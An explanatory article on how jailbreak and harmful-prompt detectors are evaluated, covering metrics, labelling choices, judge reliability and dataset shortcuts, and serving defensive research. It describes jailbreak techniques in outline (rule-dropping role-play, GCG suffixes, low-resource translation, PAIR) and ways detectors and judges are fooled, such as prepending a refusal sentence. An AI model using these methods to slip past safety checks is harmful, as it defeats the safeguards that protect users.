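# Validating jailbreak and harmful-prompt detectors: how they are tested and why reported scores run high

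## What detectors do and what the first evaluations reported

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) give an answer that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as a role-play in which the model plays a character without rules. Others come from a computer search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. Translating a request into a language such as Zulu can also work, because safety training tends to be weaker in such languages, and so can splitting it into parts that each look innocent. *SoK*, a survey of defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), catalogues these and many other techniques. A harmful request is a prompt that asks for dangerous or forbidden content, with or without a jailbreak technique.

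A detector is any system that scores prompts to identify jailbreaks or harmful requests. Developers run it alongside the model, and when the score is too high, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's reply. An attack then succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the model answers it. One advantage is that developers don't have to retrain the model, but a detector also introduces a new kind of error because it can block harmless requests.

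### The main designs

Perplexity filters were among the earliest. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for a whole text. For a text W of n tokens, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

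where the sum runs over all n tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20; at 1 in 5,000 it would be 5,000. Fluent prose therefore scores low and gibberish scores high, and the filter blocks whatever lies above a limit. A windowed version computes the figure over short stretches of the prompt, so that a burst of gibberish does not disappear into the average of a long and otherwise fluent text.

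The perplexity filter works very well against attacks like GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that adjusts a suffix token by token until the model stops refusing. The resulting suffix is usually unreadable. The filter has little to detect in attacks written in plain language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on defending Google's Gemini models against instructions planted in emails, reports that perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly on one that produces readable text.

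A guard model is a language model or text classifier trained on labelled examples to mark prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API are both text classifiers. The Moderation API is an online service that returns a probability for each of 11 categories of unsafe content, and researchers usually take the highest as the prompt's score. Llama Guard is a full language model. Its developers took Llama-2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 10,000 prompts and replies so that it generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the score. A general model such as GPT-4 can also be asked to classify a prompt or reply without further training, but it then returns a label and no score.

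An activation probe classifies a prompt using the model's internal state rather than the text. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. The probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, usually those at the last token. It adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for a commercial service. The best-known early example is TaskTracker, introduced in *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or email that the model reads on a user's behalf. TaskTracker records the activations after the model reads the user's task and again after it reads the outside text. The probe then classifies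 the difference between the two sets of activations, on the assumption that a new instruction in the text will affect that difference in a detectable way.

The remaining design compares each new prompt with a reference set of example prompts. GradSafe, which Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, introduced, is the clearest case, and it works in these steps:

1. Pair a prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient, that is, how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely.
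2. Do this for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, and keep the slices of the model in which the harmful prompts give similar gradients and the harmless ones do not.
3. For a new prompt, compute the gradients in those slices and average their cosine similarity to the stored harmful ones (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way). That average is the score.

Reference sets can be much larger than four prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines MTK, a detector that uses 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. MTK scores a new prompt by how the two kinds are mixed among its nearest neighbours at each layer of the model.

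Some detectors don't fit a single category. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which is for models that take images as well as text, reads activations as a probe does but doesn't train a classifier. At each layer, it converts the activations into weights over the model's vocabulary and measures how closely these match a fixed list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". It uses a dozen example prompts, six safe and six unsafe, to choose which layers to include.

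### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all these designs return a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a prompt. The table shows eight invented prompts, three attacks and five harmless ones, with the scores an imaginary detector might give them.

| Prompt | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play that tells the model to drop its rules, then asks for a bomb recipe | attack | 0.95 |
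| "How do I kill a Python process?" | harmless | 0.80 |
| Request for a phishing email, cut into innocent-looking parts | attack | 0.70 |
| "Write a murder scene for my crime novel" | harmless | 0.60 |
| Request for stolen card numbers, translated into Zulu | attack | 0.40 |
| "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | harmless | 0.30 |
| "Summarise the minutes of this meeting" | harmless | 0.20 |
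| "Give me a recipe for carrot cake" | harmless | 0.05 |

Set the threshold at 0.50 and the detector flags the top four prompts. Three numbers describe the result.

- The detection rate is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. Here it catches two of three, or 67%. Papers also call this the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: two of five, or 40%.
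- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks: two of four, or 50%.

All three rates depend on the threshold as much as on the detector. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives, but the detector then catches only the role-play attack, so the detection rate falls to 33%. Lowering it to 0.35 lets the detector catch all three attacks, with the false-positive rate still at 40%. Precision also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If the set held ten harmless prompts with the same spread of scores, a threshold of 0.50 would flag four of them, and precision would drop from 50% to 33% while the other two rates stayed the same.

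AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Three attacks and five harmless prompts form 15 pairs. The role-play scores higher than all five harmless prompts, the phishing request higher than four, and the Zulu request higher than three, so the attack scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in which the attack scores higher.

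Some papers use a related measure, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each attack found, and average those values. In the toy set they are 1 of 1, 2 of 3, and 3 of 5, which average 0.76. The same ranking scored 0.80 on the previous measure. Random guessing also scores differently on the two measures. Its AUPRC is about the share of attacks in the test set, here 0.375, so an AUPRC means little unless the reader knows that share.

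According to Tehabsim and colleagues, evaluations of detectors that read a model's internals usually summarize performance with AUROC and AUPRC. The first evaluations did too, though perplexity filters were a partial exception.

### What the early papers claimed

The table lists early results for four detectors and the data behind them. The perplexity figures come from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which tested several simple defences against GCG.

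| Detector | Prompts it should flag | Prompts it should pass | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, 2023 | Prompts with suffixes made by GCG | Plain requests from AdvBench | Flagged every attack and nothing else |
| GradSafe, 2024 | ToxicChat: user prompts labelled toxic | ToxicChat: the other user prompts | AUPRC 0.755 |
| GradSafe, 2024 | XSTest: 200 unsafe prompts | XSTest: 250 safe prompts | AUPRC 0.936 |
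| TaskTracker, 2024 | 31,134 passages with an inserted instruction | 31,134 clean passages | AUROC 0.994 to 0.999 at the best layer of each of six models |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA, 2025 | XSTest: 200 unsafe prompts | XSTest: 250 safe prompts | AUROC 0.868 |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA, 2025 | Text jailbreaks from FigStep | 300 queries written for the study | AUROC 0.976 |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA, 2025 | Image jailbreaks from FigStep | MM-Vet image questions | AUROC 0.846 |
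| HiddenDetect on LLaVA, 2025 | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet image questions | AUROC 0.997 |

The perplexity filter's perfect result comes from a narrow test. The attacks carried a 20-token suffix that GCG had optimised over 500 steps against two open models. The prompts that the filter let through came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter distinguished gibberish from fluent text. It would have passed a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe, which was the right behaviour for its purpose. The same study then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and whose search favoured low-perplexity suffixes. These attacks got past the plain filter almost every time, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

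In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that filtering on perplexity alone flagged some ordinary prompts as attacks. They added prompt length as a second signal in a small decision-tree classifier, and reported that it removed these false positives and caught most of the attacks in their test set.

GradSafe's scores were lower, but they came from a different kind of test. Xie and colleagues used the official test half of ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts that real users typed to a chatbot, labeled for toxicity. They also used XSTest, a set of short prompts written for testing, including harmless ones meant to catch systems that overreact to alarming words. The main claim was that GradSafe outperformed other detectors. On ToxicChat, it reached an AUPRC of 0.755, against 0.635 for Llama Guard and 0.604 for OpenAI's Moderation API. On XSTest, it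 reached 0.936, against 0.889 for Llama Guard and 0.779 for the Moderation API. The result was striking because GradSafe used four reference prompts and no further training, while Llama Guard had been trained on thousands of examples.

Xie and colleagues also reported precision and detection rate at a fixed threshold of 0.25 for both datasets, which makes their result easier to use. On ToxicChat, GradSafe caught 67% of the toxic prompts, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. On XSTest, it caught 95% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.856. Since XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, these figures imply that GradSafe caught 190 unsafe prompts and flagged 32 safe ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 13%, which can't be read from the AUPRC of 0.936. GPT-4, asked for a one-word verdict, did slightly better on XSTest, catching 97% with a precision of 0.878, but did worse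 than GradSafe on ToxicChat when precision and detection rate are combined.

The choice of reference prompts also had some effect. When the researchers drew the two harmful prompts at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042 over ten draws. Redrawing the two harmless prompts hardly changed the AUPRC.

TaskTracker's probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect. It was trained on more than 800,000 passages, half of which contained an inserted instruction, and none of those instructions were jailbreaks or malicious requests. The test instructions came from other sources: programming tasks from Code Alpaca, harmful questions from BeaverTails and Do-Not-Answer, and 250 ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. The researchers inserted the programming tasks and harmful questions into passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension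 dataset, and the longer jailbreaks into passages from HotPotQA, a similar dataset that also supplied the clean examples. The programming tasks were harmless but counted as attacks because the documents should not have contained any instructions to the model. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe detects misplaced instructions, whatever they ask for.

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether the result might be misleading. In one test, the clean passages contained the same questions as the attacked ones, but phrased as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering…") instead of as orders. A probe on the model's first layer, which is close to the raw words, had an AUROC of only 0.618, while one on a later layer still reached 0.997. This is decent evidence that the later probe detects more than vocabulary. Another test used about 13,000 examples from a private collection, with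 longer documents, several languages and more code. TaskTracker scored 0.934 there without retraining and 0.989 after training on similar data. Prompt Guard, which had scored 0.974 on the main test set, fell to 0.728.

HiddenDetect extended the evaluation to models that accept images. Many of its harmful prompts contain the forbidden request as text in an image. Its harmless prompts come from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images that other researchers wrote to measure a model's general ability. HiddenDetect's AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On all three models, it scored higher than every other method compared, including a perplexity filter that averaged 0.719 on LLaVA.

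GradSafe was another of those rivals, and its scores show the risk of comparing such tables across papers. Its inventors had reported 0.936 on XSTest, while Jiang and colleagues reported 0.714. The first number is an AUPRC with Llama-2 as the underlying model and the second is an AUROC with LLaVA, so both may well be correct. Jiang and colleagues wrote that they used AUROC following earlier work, including GradSafe, although GradSafe's main measure was AUPRC.

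By 2026 Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, could describe an AUROC above 0.99 as what the standard tests in this field tend to report. Two terms, working definitions for this text and not the papers' own, keep such first results apart from later ones:

- A preliminary evaluation is a first test, usually on public datasets that also served in development, summed up in one ranking score.
- A validated evaluation is a test of a detector and threshold, both frozen beforehand, on separate and realistic data, with error rates and their uncertainty.

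## Deciding what counts as a correct detection

Detection rates and false-positive rates measure how well a detector's flags match the labels, so their meaning depends on what the labels stand for. Papers on jailbreak detection use labels that stand for three different things, often without specifying which.

- **Harmful request:** the prompt asks for something dangerous or forbidden, however the user words it.
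- **Attempted jailbreak:** the prompt uses a technique for getting round the model's rules, whether or not it works.
- **Successful jailbreak:** a particular model answered the prompt with harmful content.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, write these as H(x), W(x) and Y_m(x), where x is the prompt and m is the model that receives it. Y has the subscript m because the same prompt can work on one model and fail on another. A success label also needs a judge, a person or program that decides whether the reply is harmful. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a survey, includes the judge in its definition. Under that definition, an attacker turns a harmful request P into a disguised prompt T(P), the model returns a reply R, and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge sees the original request because the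 disguised version may no longer resemble it.

Detectors differ in what they are meant to detect. Llama Guard labels harmful content. Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the Prompt Guard classifier, is meant to detect attempted attacks. Its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to succeed. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes another guard model, counts adversarial intent as a jailbreak risk even when no harmful output follows.

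Some evaluations use results that are weak evidence of jailbreak detection. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites strong scores on three general safety datasets as evidence that its guard model detects jailbreaks, because the datasets include some. But a guard model could score well overall by catching plainly worded harmful requests while missing the jailbreaks. The paper's separate test on WildJailbreak, a dataset built around jailbreaks, is better evidence. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a defence that bypasses parts of the model during an attack. The paper counts a true positive whenever a jailbreak prompt leads to a harmless or garbled reply, which happened for 78 of 100 prompts. That count includes any prompts the model would have refused without the defence.

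### One failed jailbreak, three labels

Suppose a user types a role-play that tells the model to drop its rules and then asks for a bomb recipe. The detector flags the prompt, but the researchers send it to the model anyway, and the model refuses. The flag is correct if the detector is meant to catch harmful requests or attempted jailbreaks. If it is meant to catch only successful jailbreaks, the prompt counts as harmless and the flag is a false positive.

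The effect on a whole test can be large. The table shows how many prompts an imaginary detector flags in an invented set of 100.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Flagged | Harmful request? | Attempted jailbreak? | Successful jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | 20 | 18 | yes | no | no |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak, refused | 20 | 16 | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak, answered | 10 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
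| Harmless request in jailbreak wording | 10 | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Ordinary harmless request | 40 | 0 | no | no | no |

The detector flags the same 42 prompts each time, but its scores depend on what counts as a correct detection. As a detector of harmful requests, it catches 39 of 50 (78%) with a false-positive rate of 6%. As a detector of attempted jailbreaks, it catches 24 of 40 (60%) with a false-positive rate of 30%, because 18 plain harmful requests now count as mistakes. As a detector of successful jailbreaks, it catches 5 of 10 (50%) with a false-positive rate of 41%.

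### Failed attacks in the test set

The public benchmark JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. It also stores jailbreak prompts that various attack methods produced for the harmful requests, and records whether each prompt worked on its target model. A researcher building a labelled test set might simply label the successful prompts as attacks and the failed ones as harmless.

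Silverstein, Golub and colleagues argue in *SusFactor* that it is unsound to count a failed jailbreak as harmless, because it still contains an overtly harmful request that a good detector should flag. Labeling it harmless therefore inflates the false-positive rate.

Their own test set counts only successful prompts as attacks. These come from three methods: GCG, PAIR and DSN. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request into a plausible story until the target complies. DSN is a relative of GCG that also discourages refusal phrases, and it appears twice, with prompts aimed at two different models. The resulting four configurations produced 338 successful attacks, and the researchers used the 100 harmless requests as the other class. Four configurations and 100 harmful requests would give 400 attempts, so up to 62 failures appear in neither class.

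On this set their detector, a text classifier also called SusFactor, reached an AUROC of 0.954. It caught 87.9% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless prompts. The paper reports the detection rate as an "attack success rate" of 12.1%, meaning the share of attacks that got past the detector. Elsewhere the term usually means the share that a model answered. If the detector had flagged 62 failed attempts at the same 87.9% rate, labelling them harmless would have added about 54 false positives to the existing nine, raising the false-positive rate from 9% to about 39%.

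The argument against labelling failed jailbreaks harmless seems right for any detector meant to catch harmful requests. If a failed jailbreak should be flagged because of the request inside it, it should also be counted as an attack. The test set leaves failed jailbreaks out instead, so it doesn't measure how often the detector catches them. The remaining attacks are those that worked on particular models, including Vicuna and Llama-2, and a developer protecting a newer model may face a different selection.

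A second benchmark in the same paper, WildGuardTest, has a different target from the detector. It has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and Silverstein and colleagues used only the prompt labels. Of the 1,699 prompts, 455 are harmless requests in the form of an attack. SusFactor flagged 110 of these (about 24%), and they account for nearly all its false positives on the benchmark. These flags would have counted as correct in a test of attempted jailbreaks.

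Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.946 on the JailbreakBench set but only 0.657 on WildGuardTest. Part of that drop is probably because Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect override attempts, while the test's labels mark harm. That mismatch doesn't explain all of its errors, since it also missed about 80% of the PAIR attacks on JailbreakBench. In a blog post on the paper, 0DIN, the company behind SusFactor, reports that Prompt Guard 2 missed only 2% of the DSN attacks, whose odd strings of characters are easier to spot than PAIR's fluent stories.

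### How reliable are success labels?

Researchers who label prompts by whether they succeed usually use an automated judge to grade the replies, which can number in the thousands. The judge is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model given grading instructions.

Papers often don't state the criterion they use to judge harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harmful.

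The same researchers used eight judges from this literature to score one set of replies to GCG attacks, 520 from Llama-2 and 520 from Llama-3. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge made Llama-2 look more vulnerable and another made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference between the two.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Other cases were plain errors. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 27 replies as successes when the annotator did not.

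*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a reply to be relevant, detailed and accurate as well as harmful. Stricter definitions can exclude many replies that looser ones count. When Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 completions that an automated judge had marked harmful, only 3 met a stricter criterion.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges against human labels on 596 model replies from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three annotators labelled each reply, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges were HarmBench's own trained classifier and three small open chat models. The table shows each judge's precision and recall against the human majority. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

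| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies called successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the same replies give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which brings the classifier's 53% down to 44%, close to the human figure. This works because the classifier misses very little. The full correction on the same data is

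true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

and for a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the correction comes from recall. Multiplying by precision alone would move its rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the truth.

The chat models were also easy to mislead. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of replies that each judge had correctly marked harmful. This flipped between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 0.4% of the classifier's. However, a GCG attack that used the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts.

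These results may not apply to every chat-model judge. Gao used one short, untuned set of grading instructions, and the dataset was the one HarmBench had used to validate the classifier that came out best. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge with written criteria matched the human labels more closely than any of the trained classifiers did, but those labels came from a single annotator.

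### A harm score can rank successful attacks too low

Luo and colleagues found that several harmful-request detectors that read a model's internals gave lower scores to the attacks that were more likely to work. The scores from these detectors therefore can't replace success labels, which take a lot of work to produce.

One study used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench, each in a plain version and a version inside a jailbreak wrapper. The wrappers came from five families, spread evenly over harmful and harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered every prompt, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies. The main detector inserts three learned vectors near the start of the input and records how strongly the last position of the prompt attends to them. A classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts turns these attention values into a score. The model answered without the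 inserted vectors, so the measurement could not affect the replies.

The score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.936 on plain prompts and 0.803 on wrapped prompts. Llama answered 5 of the harmful requests when they were plain and 27 when they were wrapped. The researchers then compared the 27 wrapped attacks that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUROC for this comparison was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of pairs.

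At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). Its detection rate over all 100 wrapped attacks, 35%, does not show this difference. The filter was still useful because it cut successful attacks from 27 to 23, but most of its correct flags were on prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

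Luo and colleagues hypothesize that this may happen because a wrapper weakens the internal features that the detector reads and separately changes whatever makes the model comply. The internal readings do seem to contain the information needed to predict success, because a classifier trained on them with success labels scored 0.930 on the wrapped prompts, though only 0.725 on WildJailbreak.

The inverse ranking held up in several further tests, but not for every detector, attack or model. Four other ways of reading Llama's internals gave scores between 0.145 and 0.248. Among published attacks, GCG and AutoDAN gave about 0.2, while PAIR gave 0.48, close to chance. Results on Mistral were also close to chance, but it answered 68% of the harmful requests without any wrapper, so the wrappers could add little. Llama Guard, applied to the prompts themselves, scored 0.507, so it ranked successful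 attacks neither higher nor lower than the rest.

The main result also depends on 27 successes labeled by an automated judge. A second judge labeled only 14 successes, all among the 27, and the AUROC with its labels was also 0.220. No human audited either set of labels.

Luo and colleagues' result is compatible with the objection in *SusFactor*. Failed jailbreaks should not be treated as harmless prompts or as substitutes for successful jailbreaks. An evaluation can label both failed and successful jailbreaks as attacks and report a separate detection rate for each.

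### What wrong labels do to a perfect detector

Whichever target an evaluation uses, some labels will be wrong. If annotators label 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts and mislabel 5% of each class at random, the set labelled "attack" will hold 950 attacks and 50 harmless prompts, and the set labelled "harmless" will hold 950 harmless prompts and 50 attacks. A perfect detector, which flags every real attack and nothing else, will flag 950 of the 1,000 prompts labelled "attack" and 50 of the 1,000 labelled "harmless", so it will appear to have a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the mislabelled prompts score like the rest of their true class, its measured AUROC will be 0.95.

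Mislabelled prompts distort the results more when the limit on false positives is strict. To reach a false-positive rate of 1% on this set, the researchers have to raise the threshold until only 10 of the "harmless" prompts score above it, all of them among the 50 mislabelled attacks. If the mislabelled attacks score like other attacks, the same threshold also misses four-fifths of the correctly labelled ones, and the perfect detector appears to catch 19%.

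The mix of prompts matters too. If a share π of the set are attacks and a share e of each class has the wrong label, then for a perfect detector

apparent detection rate = π(1 − e) / [π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e]

apparent false-positive rate = πe / [πe + (1 − π)(1 − e)]

With e at 5%, these give:

| Attacks in the set | Apparent detection rate | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
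| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |

When attacks are rare, even a small share of mislabelled harmless prompts outnumbers them.

Real judges make more mistakes than this, and the mistakes are unevenly distributed. Suppose a detector predicted perfectly which of Gao's 596 replies people would call harmful. Its detection rate would be 83% and its false-positive rate 2.5% if it were scored against the HarmBench classifier's labels, but 94% and 41% if it were scored against Qwen2.5-7B's.

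Errors of this kind can also raise scores. If a judge regularly marks parody as harmful, the same mistake appears in both the training and test data. A detector that learns the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it, so it can outscore a detector that is right about every prompt.

### Fixing the rule and checking the labels

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the target and the labelling rule before collecting any data. In the invented set of 100 prompts, a researcher who chose the target afterwards could report a false-positive rate of either 6% or 41%. The rule has to specify how to label difficult cases, especially failed jailbreaks and harmless requests in jailbreak wording. If the target is jailbreak success, the rule also has to specify the model and its version, the number of tries per prompt, the judge and its instructions, and the cutoff. The cutoff can greatly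 change the measured success rate. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

A written definition can also help a detector. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for attempted jailbreaks in 91 conversations. GPT-5 caught 60 without guidance and 71 when its instructions included a list of known techniques.

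People should then check a sample of the labels. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) shows a good way to do this for success labels. Two raters independently read 300 completions, seeing only the request and the reply, not the judge's verdict. The researchers had kept the judge's individual verdicts for 97 of these, and the judge agreed with the raters on 94.8% of those 97. In all five disagreements, the judge had called the reply a successful attack and both raters had called it safe.

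The sample should cover both classes, because the labels may be accurate for attacks but not for harmless prompts. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample's size. If raters find 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The raters' judgments also depend on what they know. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

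## Choosing the harmless and harmful test prompts

Test results can be misleading even if every label is right. Most evaluations take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, and the two usually differ in topic, vocabulary, length and style as well as in harm. A detector can score well by picking up any of the differences other than harm. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the test data but isn't what makes a prompt harmful. The table gives three invented examples, each with a mistake that the test would not reveal.

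| Shortcut | Harmful prompts in the test | Harmless prompts in the test | Mistake the test does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Weapons, drugs, fraud | Cooking, travel, homework | Flags "When did Britain ban landmines?" |
| Vocabulary | Contain "kill", "steal" or "hack" | Contain none of these words | Flags "How do I kill a Python process?" |
| Format | Long role-plays | One-line questions | Passes a one-line request for a bomb recipe |

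Easy comparisons of this kind still appear in new work. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that monitors how widely a model spreads its attention. To decide which layer to monitor, they measured how well each layer's attention score separated harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench from school maths problems in GSM8K. Across nine models, the AUROC at the best layers was close to 1.

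Simply flagging every prompt that contains no digits would probably work well on the same data, without any model, because nearly all GSM8K problems contain numbers and few AdvBench requests do. The AUROC alone therefore can't show whether the score responds to harm or to arithmetic. However, Dang and colleagues used the comparison only to pick a layer, and tested the finished defence on harder harmless prompts.

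### Probes that fail on unseen datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what activation probes learn from public datasets. They used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe read the activations at the last token in the last layer. The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets, mostly of plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and the harmless ones from four sets of instructions and questions.

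They first ran the usual kind of test, in which they combined one harmful and one harmless dataset, trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy was above 98% for every pair of datasets.

They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. This time they tested the probes on prompts from three datasets not used in training. Each contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is the detection rate, while accuracy on Dolly, a harmless set, is the share of prompts correctly let through. The table shows 4 of the 14 results, including the best and worst on HarmBench.

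| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training datasets' held-out prompts | Dolly: passed | HarmBench: caught | AdvBench: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

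Prompt format may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca contain mostly instructions ("Write…", "Give…"). A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would let AdvBench prompts through. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes let most of its prompts through.

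Next, Wang and colleagues checked whether a much simpler classifier could pass the original test. Naive Bayes counts how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, and treats each one in a new prompt as separate evidence for one class or the other. It doesn't use the language model's activations. With single words and word pairs, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. Since a classifier can do well on these datasets using vocabulary alone, the probes' high accuracy is poor evidence that they detect harm. The result doesn't prove that the probes themselves rely on vocabulary.

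#### Replacing the bomb with bread

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a harmless dataset, then tested the probes on these "cleaned" prompts.

The table shows that the probes' accuracy on cleaned prompts, meaning the share they correctly called harmless, was only 8% to 37%. They still flagged the other 63% to 92%, compared with at least 98.6% of the original harmful prompts. The paper's wording makes this result easy to misread because, according to the table's caption, the probes keep a high accuracy on cleaned prompts.

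The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts so they no longer followed the originals' pattern. The table shows the share of AdvBench-based prompts that each model's probe classified correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

| Model | Original: correctly flagged | Cleaned: correctly passed | Cleaned and reworded: correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
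| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The reworded prompts ask for the same harmless things as the cleaned ones, so the probes must have been reacting to how the requests were phrased. It is less clear which aspect of the phrasing mattered. A language model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions, and rewording by GPT-4o may have made the cleaned prompts resemble Alpaca. The cleaned prompts may also have been oddly worded, because GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that looked or sounded like the original words and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

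Vocabulary also affected the probes. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which use alarming words innocently.

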